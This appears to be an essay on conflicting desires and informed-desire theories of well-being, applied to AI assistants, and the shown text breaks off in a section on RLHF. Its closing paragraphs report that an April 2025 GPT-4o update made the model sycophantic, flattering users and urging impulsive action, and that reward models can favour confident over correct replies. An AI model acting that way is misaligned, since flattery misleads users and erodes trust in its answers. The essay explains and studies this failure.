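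The other reply is to average over all the states and give no single one authority. This works well for the tent, because its owner will use it in many moods and each day's use counts once. For childbirth, the result depends on how the hours are weighted. If every hour of the woman's life counts equally, decades of looking back outweigh a day of labour, and the calm view wins almost automatically. If only the hours in which the epidural would act count, her preference during labour settles the question. Weighting each hour by how strongly she feels also favours that preference, but it assumes that intensity measures importance, which the cool-hour philosophers would deny. Averaging makes the conflict between the states explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

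### Mistaken forecasts and different priorities

The second half of Read and van Leeuwen's experiment helps to separate the effect of hunger from the effect of choosing in advance. When they came back with the snacks a week later, they let everyone choose again. Between 62% and 82% of the people who had picked fruit, depending on the group, now took something unhealthy. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Among people who had just had lunch on both occasions, the share choosing junk food rose from 26% to about 70%.

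Those people had not misjudged their appetite, because it was the same both times. Read and van Leeuwen think they wanted to impose on next week's self a restraint they wouldn't accept today. They compare this to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette, and contrast it with a true empathy gap. People can restrain their future selves while knowing what they will want, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. But the office workers may have failed to foresee how tempting a chocolate bar would be once they could eat it immediately, which would be a forecasting error.

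An AI ordering the snacks could correct the 22-point gap in the advance choices without favoring the planner or the eater, because a person who has just eaten wants to enjoy the later snack but mispredicts what they will enjoy. If the AI delivered the apple and refused to exchange it, it would be enforcing the planner's priorities over the eater's. Perhaps it should if the eater has asked for that, but the reason would have to be the person's health or their wish to be held to a plan, rather than the fact that they made the earlier choice calmly.

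The same question helps with the birth plan. A woman who wrote "no epidural" because she expected labour to be bearable made a forecast that turned out to be wrong, so her midwife has no reason to hold her to it. Another woman may have written that she would probably beg for an epidural and wanted half an hour's encouragement first. She foresaw the request, so encouraging her respects what she asked for. If she still wants the epidural after half an hour, her plan and her request reflect different priorities, and the plan's priority isn't correct just because she was calm when she wrote it.

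I think a woman's request for pain relief in labour should usually override her earlier plan to go without it, because she bears the pain if it is refused and loses, at most, the birth she had hoped for if it is granted. The balance is different for an aroused man who wants to skip the condom, since he and his partner would have to live with any infection or pregnancy long after the arousal has gone. (If he wants to ignore a refusal, the other person's "no" is decisive whatever state he is in.) It is also different for someone who tells an AI assistant at midnight to send a furious letter of resignation. The assistant could suggest waiting until morning, which would delay the letter by a few hours, whereas a woman in labour would spend those hours in pain.

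## Unwanted wants in addiction and social media use

The woman in labour and the office worker with the chocolate bar each wanted different things at different times. People can also object to a want while they have it. A smoker may light a cigarette while wishing they didn't want to smoke.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on cases like this. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's first example is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand his patients. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. A person who does want a particular desire to move them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

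Frankfurt then imagines three drug addicts who always give in to the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He thereby identifies with that desire, making it more truly his own, and withdraws from the other. He can therefore say that the craving moves him against his will, even though the craving is his. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it faded. The third addict, the "wanton", has no view about which of his desires should win.

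An observer who saw only the drug-taking couldn't tell these men apart. Yet hiding the drug might be a kindness to the unwilling addict, while it would thwart the willing one. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada, 2017) defends this verdict.

### Acting against one's better judgment

Unlike Frankfurt's addicts, who cannot resist, most people who watch one more video could stop and think they should. In a 1970 essay, Donald Davidson asked how people can act against their own judgment like this. He defined weakness of will as intentionally doing one thing while believing you could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Such action seems impossible if people do what they most want to do and most want to do what they judge best.

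Davidson answers that the person makes two different judgments. "All things considered, I should go to bed" means that the reasons, taken together, favour bed. Watching another video expresses a separate judgment, that watching is the better thing to do. These judgments don't contradict each other, but the person is irrational because they fail to do what their reasons, taken together, favour.

In one of Davidson's examples, the more disciplined desire is the one that overrides a person's better judgment, which reverses the usual story. A man lying comfortably in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, everything considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but his feeling that he ought to brush is too strong and he gets up. An AI that always sided with a user's more disciplined desire would have gone against this man's own judgment about what to do.

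### People who limit their own phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how far people's phone use exceeds what they would choose in advance. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones. Participants installed an Android app that logged their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

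A random 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. When time ran out, some could get more immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't get more at all. Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

| Treatment | Period | Reduction in daily use, compared with the control group |
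|---|---|---|
| Optional limits | 12 weeks | 22 minutes (16%) |
| Payment | The three paid weeks | 56 minutes (39%) |
| Payment | The next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Payment | The three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 89% of the people who could set a limit did so, though none had to. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is better evidence of a second-order volition than a complaint about scrolling would be, because these people expected an urge and acted in advance to restrain it.

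The researchers' model describes the urge with one number. If u(x) is the value a person places in advance on spending x minutes on the apps, then in the moment they choose as if the value were

u(x) + γx

where γ (gamma) is the strength of temptation. Each minute looks better by γ than it did beforehand, so the person watches for longer than they would have chosen. The model also includes habit, because the payments kept reducing use after they had ended. Using the apps today increases the appetite for them tomorrow, so removing temptation permanently would eventually save more than the 22 minutes that limits saved. The estimate is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

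That figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as the rate at which habits fade. It also counts every departure from the advance choice as a self-control problem, but the earlier plan isn't necessarily right. The effects on well-being slightly favor the plans. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, while the smaller gain from limits (0.04) could be due to chance.

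People also vary widely around that average. In the model, self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. An assistant that cut everyone's use by 31% would impose restraint on many people who didn't want it.

The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that fewer people would have used the feature without that guidance. Short videos have also become far more common since 2020.

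### What engagement reveals

A social media platform measures how long people watch, but it usually doesn't know whether they wish they had stopped. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2022 paper why this matters even for a platform that wants only to make its users happy. In their model, engagement reflects both a user's impulsive side, which keeps watching whatever is hard to stop watching, and a reflective side, which weighs the value of watching against other uses of the time.

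In a much simplified version with invented numbers, a woman opens an app. To her reflective side, the first few minutes on it are worth 3 points each, later minutes are worth nothing, and any minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 point.

| Version of the app | Worthwhile minutes | Further minutes on impulse | Length of session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
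| Harder to put down | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Better videos | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Much harder to put down | 5 | 12 | 17 | 15 − 17 = −2 |

The second and third versions both double the length of her session, so a platform that tracked only viewing time would rate them equally, although one halves the app's value to her and the other doubles it. With the fourth version, she would be better off deleting the app. If she realizes this, the platform will see her engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

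Allcott and colleagues draw a similar line between addictive and engaging features. People choosing in advance would rather do without an addictive feature, while an engaging one makes them want to allow themselves more time. The distinction also matters legally. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. But viewing time alone can't show whether a feature is addictive or engaging, and the brief calls for more research on how to tell.

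One alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, for a study published in 2025. Each user rated posts from their own engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological feed of posts by accounts they followed. Of the political posts, 62% expressed anger in the engagement-ranked feed, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and users didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. They did slightly prefer its posts overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide.

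The researchers then reordered the posts by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. The new feed contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but it risked creating an echo chamber, because people were less keen to see posts from the other side. Since the feed only reordered posts that people had already rated, the study couldn't show whether anyone would have been happier after a month of using it.

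Later experiments changed the feeds people actually used. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of more than a thousand Americans before the 2024 election. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt cooler by a similar amount. This result matters to anyone who wants to be less angry about politics, but it doesn't show how many people want that.

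Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 X users spent seven weeks with either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on some political issues became more conservative. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow.

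This makes it harder to work out what a user wants apart from the platform's influence. The list of accounts a user follows reflects the algorithm's ranking as well as the user's own choices. Some users may be glad to have found those accounts and others may not, and switching off the algorithm doesn't show which users are glad.

### Why should the higher desire win?

Suppose an AI knows that a user has a want and wishes not to have it. One appealing argument for refusing to satisfy the want is that it is not fully the user's own, because the user rejects it, and so an assistant that satisfies the craving does not serve the user.

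Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that a second-order desire doesn't gain authority just by favoring one side of a conflict between desires. It is still a desire, and adding it to the conflict may only "increase the number of contenders". Someone could care as little about which second-order desire wins as the wanton addict cares about his cravings. If a second-order desire needs the backing of a third-order one, the third-order desire will need a fourth-order one, and so on without end.

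Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and thought a person could stop it by identifying decisively with a desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary, and that if decisive commitment is what makes a desire a person's own, the desire's order doesn't matter. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of such commitment was "terribly obscure".

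The regress can arise in ordinary life. A woman wants to watch videos in the evening but wishes she didn't, which is a second-order desire. She is also tired of policing her evenings and would like to lose that wish, which is a third-order desire. An AI that plays the videos may be following her third-order desire, whereas one that refuses goes no further than the second.

Watson's own proposal distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face while seeing nothing good in doing so. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends they would say make for a good and defensible life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually first ask which action is worth doing, then form wishes about their own desires based on the answer.

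An assistant can therefore try to find out whether a second-order desire reflects what the person values. A man who wants to stop watching videos at night because they leave him too tired to play with his daughter in the morning is reporting a value. If he wants to stop only because his flatmate sneers at him, the desire may reflect his values much less. But Watson's test relies on what people judge when they are calm, and calm people also make mistakes, especially about states they aren't in.

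Shame is a harder case. In lecture notes from Pomona College, students are asked to think of someone who would be freer if they acted on a desire they wish they didn't have. An example might be a gay man who has grown up believing his attraction to men is sinful. He wants to be rid of the attraction, and Frankfurt's structure alone gives no reason to discount this second-order desire. Frankfurt says in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought.

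Watson holds that an attitude people acquire from their upbringing may be as independent of their judgment as hunger is. His example is a person who still recoils from divorce but no longer sees any justification for staying married. If the gay man's shame is like that, it isn't one of his values. But if he sincerely believes the doctrine, the shame seems to express a value under Watson's test, and an AI following the test would help him suppress the attraction.

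Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, bases authority on how a person's concerns fit together. He pictures the mind as a web. The core contains the convictions, projects and values around which the person has built much of their life, such as raising a family or pursuing the truth, and the edge contains passing whims and many desires for particular things. Second-order desires usually reflect the core, which is why they often seem to represent the person. When the two conflict, Noggle gives priority to the core. He would correct desires near the edge to fit the core but leave the core largely as it is, since otherwise the person could no longer identify with the result.

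On this view, whether the gay man's wish should take priority depends on how much of his life rests on his faith, and how much on love and companionship. Being about another desire isn't enough to give it priority. Both his faith and his need for love may be central. Noggle discusses a similar conflict in a man devoted to Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness, whose principles deprive him of the friendships he also wants. Such a man has to ask which of his values to keep, and so partly what kind of person to be. Noggle also accepts that there is no sharp line between what is central to a person and what is peripheral.

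Of the three accounts, Noggle's is the most convincing on why some wants matter more than others, but it is the hardest for an AI to apply. A year of messages might show what a person talks about most without showing what the rest of their life depends on. Noggle's account is also a theory of well-being, so even correctly identifying someone's core wouldn't by itself entitle an assistant to refuse their requests.

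### A request at 2 a.m.

One Sunday afternoon, a man tells his AI assistant not to play him short videos after midnight, even if he asks. He explains that he has been falling asleep at work. At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, he asks for some. The assistant could respond in several ways, depending on whose judgment it follows.

| Response | What the assistant does | Whose judgment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding | Refuses because it infers that he wishes he didn't want the videos | The assistant's |
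| Delaying | Waits ten minutes, then plays them if he still wants them | His, at 2.10 a.m. |
| Reminding | Mentions what he said on Sunday, then does as he asks | His, at 2 a.m. |
| Following his limit | Refuses because he told it to | His, on Sunday |

He gets no videos whether the assistant overrides his request or follows the limit he set on Sunday, but only overriding requires an answer to Watson. To override, the assistant has to assume both that it has found his real wish and that this wish outranks his request. It can follow the limit without deciding whether second-order desires are special, because he set the limit for exactly this situation.

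Normally the assistant should follow the later instruction, which here is Wednesday's request. But he had said "even if I ask", so he foresaw the request and didn't want it to count as a change of mind. If he had left those words out, the assistant could not be sure that he meant to bind himself, and a reminder would be the better response.

A reminder helps someone who has forgotten the rule or lost track of the time. It probably does little for someone who, like Davidson's weak-willed person, already knows what he thinks best. A delay suits him better if the temptation fades quickly. Allcott and colleagues argue for a short wait because people feel less temptation when they are deciding what to do a few minutes from now, but they are still analysing how the different delays in their experiment compared. The limits built into most phones don't impose a wait, because users can dismiss them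 at once.

The man also needs a way to override the limit. Suppose he can't sleep because he is worried about his father, who went into hospital that evening. His Sunday rule was about getting to work rested, and he probably wasn't thinking of a night like this. If the assistant refuses to make any exception, it enforces the rule in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. But if it accepts any excuse, he will soon learn what to say. A ten-minute wait is a reasonable compromise, because it is only a minor inconvenience if the need is real.

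He should be able to cancel the rule too, with the change taking effect the next day, as in the experiment. Participants could also abandon limits for good, and only about 4% did.

All of this applies only because he set the limit. If he had just complained that he watches too many videos, the assistant would have no instruction to follow. People complain about habits they don't intend to give up. The assistant could mention the complaint once, and then it should play the videos.

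## The fully informed adviser

The man who banned himself from watching late-night videos knew from experience what another week of falling asleep at work would be like. People choosing a career or a marriage usually have no such experience, and they can't get it by reading. Several philosophers have therefore defined a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant about the lives open to them. In the most developed version, an imaginary, fully informed and rational version of the person, called an ideal adviser, decides what the actual person should want.

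### How the adviser took shape

Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's view, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option is better for them. Henry Sidgwick required this acquaintance to be "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the option would be like. A woman thinking of moving to a remote island may know how often winter storms cancel the ferry, which is an intellectual forecast. An emotional forecast would also let her feel what a third week without fresh food or visitors would be like.

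Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy tests a person's existing desires against repeated, vivid reminders of the facts. But this can destroy a desire without showing that it was mistaken. For example, a surgeon who vividly pictured each patient's children before every operation might lose the desire to operate without learning anything that counts against surgery.

David Lewis required less knowledge than Brandt did. His idealized person must be able to imagine things with complete accuracy but doesn't need to know every fact, so the woman must be able to imagine the winter but doesn't need to know the island's geology. Lewis also looked to second-order desires, because he held that valuing something means desiring to desire it.

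Suppose a walker lost in fog wants to find a signpost. If she were fully informed, she would know where she was and have no use for one. A theory that identifies her good with what she would want for herself if fully informed therefore implies, absurdly, that finding a signpost does her no good. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking instead what her informed self would want her to want, given that she is lost in the fog.

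*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) calls the actual person A and the adviser A+. A+ reasons and remembers perfectly, and knows A's history, body and psychology, as well as every possibility open to A. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want.

A+ knows that the left-hand path leads home, so instead of settling for the signpost, A+ might simply want the walker to want to go left. But as far as the walker knows, that path could end at a cliff. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self can't want a person to want something that would be irrational for them to want. Its reasonable advice is therefore limited by the information it could reliably convey to them. A real helper who knew the way could just tell the walker, but an imaginary adviser conveys nothing, so the theory has to stipulate how much information the adviser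 could pass on.

### Can one mind know every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. His argument begins with the claims that people can judge some lives properly only by living them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another as they otherwise would have.

An adviser who had to compare all of a woman's possible first kisses would need to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anybody, which would be impossible after the first. The same problem arises on a larger scale. An adviser who remembers Paris and Lagos can't find out what life is like for someone who has never left the valley where she was born and has never wanted to.

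The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember each, but memories of earlier lives would distort the later ones. Campbell gives the example of lives that all include 1963, where the news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock the adviser only in the first. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Campbell compares recovering them to waking from a dream that seemed real and remembering it vividly.

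Sobel thinks amnesia only postpones the problem. When the memories return, the adviser remembers the valley as someone who has lived thousands of other lives, and may now see what was complete contentment as a lack of curiosity. Remembering everything suddenly might even drive the adviser mad. A person's outlook also changes over the years, so the informed version of her at twenty may disagree with the informed version at sixty, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

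Sobel's last objection is that the adviser might pity the actual person so much that it would want her dead. With its far greater understanding, the adviser could see her life as people might see their own after a severe brain injury. Death may sometimes be better for a person, but the adviser would be comparing her life with its own rather than judging whether hers was worth living.

Yudkowsky replied that this reaction probably comes from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's own position. An adviser without that habit, and with an accurate model of how the woman feels, would see an improvement in her life as she would see it. This answers the pity objection well, but it requires changing how the adviser weighs losses, not just giving it better information.

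Two other critics doubted that a perfect forecast was possible. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can be represented vividly in different ways, each with a different effect on what people want, a problem the dementia video also had. Don Loeb emphasized in 1995 that it would take many lifetimes to learn enough and that further information could keep changing the verdict. Limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would make their good depend implausibly on when they lived.

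### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

Sobel's critics accuse him of demanding too much of the adviser. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the 1994 argument and finds that it works only if the adviser must never err. Every moral system fails by that standard. A person whose principles forbid killing conscious beings may be unable to tell whether a computer that says it is conscious really is, but nobody thinks this refutes the principles. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, argues that an adviser could judge a life from knowledge about it without adopting the outlook of the person living it.

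Acquaintance may also come in degrees. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people cannot assess certain experiences in advance because they don't know what having them is like. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* replies that people can know this to varying degrees. Someone with a long romantic history can't have another first kiss, but she can remember hers, and she knows more about first kisses from that memory than she would from a lecture on the nerves of the lips.

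Campbell offers a way to compare lives even when some differences are too small to detect. The adviser compares each life with every other, awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. Suppose the adviser can't separate life X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. The scores are:

| Life | Against the other two | Points |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ties with Y, beats Z | 3 |
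| Y | Ties with X, ties with Z | 2 |
| Z | Ties with Y, loses to X | 1 |

The scoring turns a series of uncertain comparisons into a ranking. It wouldn't help the woman whose preferences among three flats formed a circle, because each flat wins once and loses once, so all three get two points. Campbell's method also ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside. As he says, the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and an informed self would probably not want that life for them.

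A gap in the adviser's knowledge is serious if the adviser's verdict is supposed to define what is good for a person, but matters much less if the verdict is only evidence of it. A doctor's prognosis, for example, is useful even if the doctor has never had the disease.

### Why listen to the adviser?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if a perfect adviser is possible, its advice might have no authority over the person it is meant for. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, the adviser has to empathize with them. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

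The comparison with chocolate is only partly fair. The chocolate-obsessed self has a different taste, whereas the empathetic adviser has also noticed something true about the friends. If the tactless woman would mind losing them, the adviser can appeal to a concern she already has. If she wouldn't, the advice rests on a concern she doesn't share, and Rosati's objection applies in full.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this argument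 raises hard problems but doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible.

A related complaint is that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't address what kind of person she should be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are among a person's motives, so a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to take the adviser seriously. This defends the adviser's authority for people who have suitable ideals, but not for a woman who is happy to be tactless.

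Rosati's objections don't rule out more modest idealizations. Norlin notes that they don't apply to a theory that requires only the knowledge a person is capable of having, and Rosati describes ordinary optimal conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and has the available information. In 1996 she proposed using only conditions that the person would accept as authoritative when sober and aware. A house buyer, for example, might defer to a version of herself who has read the surveyor's report but not to one who has lived ten thousand lives.

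An AI adviser could try to earn its authority through conversation. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, argues that personalized AI advisers should reason with their users, partly to guard against what he calls value hijacking. They would point out mismatches between a user's stated values, aspirational values and actions, while keeping the user involved in the decision. Such an adviser can tell the tactless woman how her friends feel and find out whether she cares.

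### A parliament of selves

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson answered Sobel by replacing the single adviser with many. They wanted a method for an AI to learn what is good for a person accurately enough to act on it, and didn't claim to define that good. A computer would simulate versions of the person that started from different ages and developed along different paths. Some of them would then sit in a parliament to vote on choices and make trades. Muehlhauser and Williamson adapted the parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested one for people unsure which moral theory is right.

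The parliament solves the problem of too many voices by giving each voice a vote. No member needs amnesia, because each lives only one life. One member can have her first kiss at fifteen and another at forty. But no member experiences both, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own life because she has nothing to compare them with. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept this, since the parliament only has to be accurate enough to be useful.

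Bykvist gives a harder test in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He imagines someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. Suppose her parliament has 100 members who vote on whether she should marry, each according to her own preference.

| Members from married lives | Members from single lives | Votes for marrying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
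| 60 | 40 | 40 | She stays single |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | She marries |

Whoever allots the seats decides the result. Giving each kind of life seats in proportion to its probability would be partly circular, because the probability that she marries depends partly on what the parliament decides. If the vote were tied, members who cared more about another question, such as whether to live abroad, could break the tie by giving way on marriage in exchange for getting their way on that question. The result would then depend on what else was up for negotiation, and would be little evidence of whether marriage would be good for her.

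The parliament's members also need vetting. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing members at random could give insane members power. In his reply, Yudkowsky imagined a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks it is wonderful. He didn't want that version's craving to count as a reason to give him the drug, and preferred to let his present values judge what his future selves would experience. But excluding the addict requires deciding in advance which changes in a person's values are improvements, which the parliament's votes were supposed to help decide.

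Some of the old objections still apply. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that members with very good lives might still look down on the actual person and vote for her death. They also worry that simulations accurate enough to vote might be people to whom the designer has obligations. Rosati could add that a hundred strangers have no more authority over someone than one stranger.

Even so, the parliament could supply useful evidence. If nearly every version of a man regrets taking up smoking, however the designer picks the members, the man would be foolish to ignore them. If the answer depends on which members the designer picks, as in Bykvist's case, the AI learns that its simulations can't settle the matter.

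### Why idealize at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) doubts that someone who thinks desires make things good has a reason to idealize those desires, even if doing so were possible. He compares this to a watch whose reading determined the time. People would have no reason to repair it, because it could not be wrong.

Enoch considers three other justifications, which Sobel sets out in his 2009 reply. The first is that idealized desires fit people's judgments about what is good for them better than actual desires do, but many different theories could match those judgments, so a good fit isn't enough. The second is Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice, in which people who are unsure about an option try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in facts about value that are independent of their desires. The third keeps the practice but rejects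 the belief behind it. Enoch concedes that his argument does little damage to this revisionary view. That is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, many defenders of idealization held the view all along.

Sobel also finds it odd to suspect these philosophers of rigging their theories to get the answers they wanted. A common complaint against the ideal adviser is that nobody can tell what it would say, so it would be hard to use it to get a particular answer.

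Sobel's main reply rests on the same idea as his ice-cream test. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. She would lose this desire if she pictured the marriage accurately. Sobel concludes that an informed desire is more truly for its object, because it responds to the option as it really is. This gives a subjectivist, someone who thinks that what is good for a person depends on their desires, a reason to prefer informed desires without first deciding which things are good.

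Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Part of their theory's appeal is that a person's good can't be alien to them, and he thinks only actual desires guarantee this. Sobel finds that implausible. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it has no reason to feel alienated from it, and visitors who ask locals where to eat don't regard the desires they form afterwards as alien. Actual desires can also be alien to the person who has them, as when an addict wants a drug but wishes they didn't.

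### What an accurate picture doesn't change

Sobel's reply justifies giving people an accurate idea of what their options would be like, but it doesn't by itself justify making their wants consistent. Even with a perfect forecast of a year in each of the three flats, the woman's preferences might still be circular, and she would have no false beliefs about the flats left to correct.

The reply also doesn't support endless reflection. More thought helps as long as it improves her understanding of the options, for instance by revealing that the cheapest flat floods every spring. If she already understands the flats accurately and another century of argument gives her a taste for austerity, her preference has changed without correcting any mistake about them. Anyone who thinks the later preference is better needs a reason that Sobel's argument doesn't supply.

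Added virtue is a less clear case. Accuracy alone wouldn't rid Harriet of her malice towards her co-worker. But Rosati's example of the tactless woman suggests that a person may need empathy to understand what a friend goes through, and acquiring empathy may change what she wants. One could leave the friend out and forecast only what the woman's own life would feel like to her. That would preserve her character but omit something real about the option. So an idealization that aims only at accuracy can still change a person's intrinsic wants.

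Sobel mentions another defence, in the spirit of David Hume, that would support requiring more information. If the role of reason is to discover what is true, then a desire formed in light of all the facts is as rational as a desire can be. He sets this defence aside because defenders of idealization don't seem to have had it in mind, since neither Lewis nor Williams asked for all the facts.

### Staying with actual desires

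Some philosophers who base well-being on desires see no need to idealize them. Murphy (1999) defends a simple theory, on which satisfying a person's actual desires is what benefits them. He says other theorists have two reasons for appealing to what people would want if they knew more: some desires rest on false beliefs, and people lack other desires only because they don't know enough. Murphy thinks neither reason justifies the change, and that the simple theory can handle desires based on false beliefs in a principled way. In the case of the sweetheart, for example, a defender of actual desires could say that the woman wants a happy marriage, so a miserable one wouldn't satisfy that desire.

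Donald Hubin reaches a similar position by relying on actual intrinsic desires, but Enoch isn't satisfied with this either and asks why only intrinsic desires should count. He puts the same question to Noggle, who favors the desires central to a person's identity. By this standard, almost any selection among desires needs a defence, whether or not it involves imagining an informed self. Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel, and titled his reply *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

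For a helper, the two approaches agree about the doomed marriage. They differ more when information would create a new desire, as it might for Sobel's pineapple novice. If that person has no wider desire for pleasant tastes, a theory of actual desires gives the helper no reason to bring pineapple. An informed-desire theory does, but the helper doesn't have to rely on predicting whether the person will like it. Sobel cites the parent's plea, "try it, you might like it", and an AI assistant could say the same. It could also suggest that the woman rent on the island for a winter before she sells her house. Nobody can try out having a child first, so the assistant would have to rely on what it can tell her and on what other parents report.

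## What rater feedback, debate and amplification aim at

Developers train AI assistants largely by rewarding replies that people prefer, or that another AI model predicts people would prefer. If an assistant suggests renting on an island for a winter before selling a house, it does so partly because somebody once judged similar advice to be good. The degree of idealization therefore depends on the conditions under which people judge replies. A rater who compares two replies in a minute gives something close to an expressed want, while one who spends a week checking their claims gives something closer to an informed preference. Developers choose a degree of idealization whenever they choose a training method, though they seldom describe the choice this way.

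*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports a similar point from Micah Carroll and colleagues, who studied AI systems whose users' preferences change over time. Methods that learn by imitating people favour the preferences those people had when they demonstrated the task. Recommendation systems that maximize engagement favour what users want at each moment, and training on ratings favours what people think after the interaction.

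### Pairwise ratings and the reward model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater, often a contractor working from the developer's written guidelines, reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, a second network that scores any reply. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as.

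A logistic formula, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out in *RLHS*, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and β measures how reliably raters pick the one with the higher score. If β is 1, raters split evenly between replies with equal scores, 73% of them prefer a reply that is one point ahead, and 88% prefer one that is two points ahead. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

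The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. If raters sometimes misread a reply, errors in different directions largely cancel out. But if most raters prefer a confident reply to a correct one because they can't check the facts, the reward model will score confidence highly. It can't distinguish this error from a real preference. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same problem in inferring values from any behaviour.

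RLHF aims at the verdict a typical rater would give after a quick read. Guidelines can make that verdict a little more considered, for example by telling raters to look up factual claims or mark down flattery, but these corrections come from whoever wrote the guidelines. The rater is usually not the user, so a user with unusual values gets advice that reflects someone else's preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

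In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally showed what a shallow target can produce. Its update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

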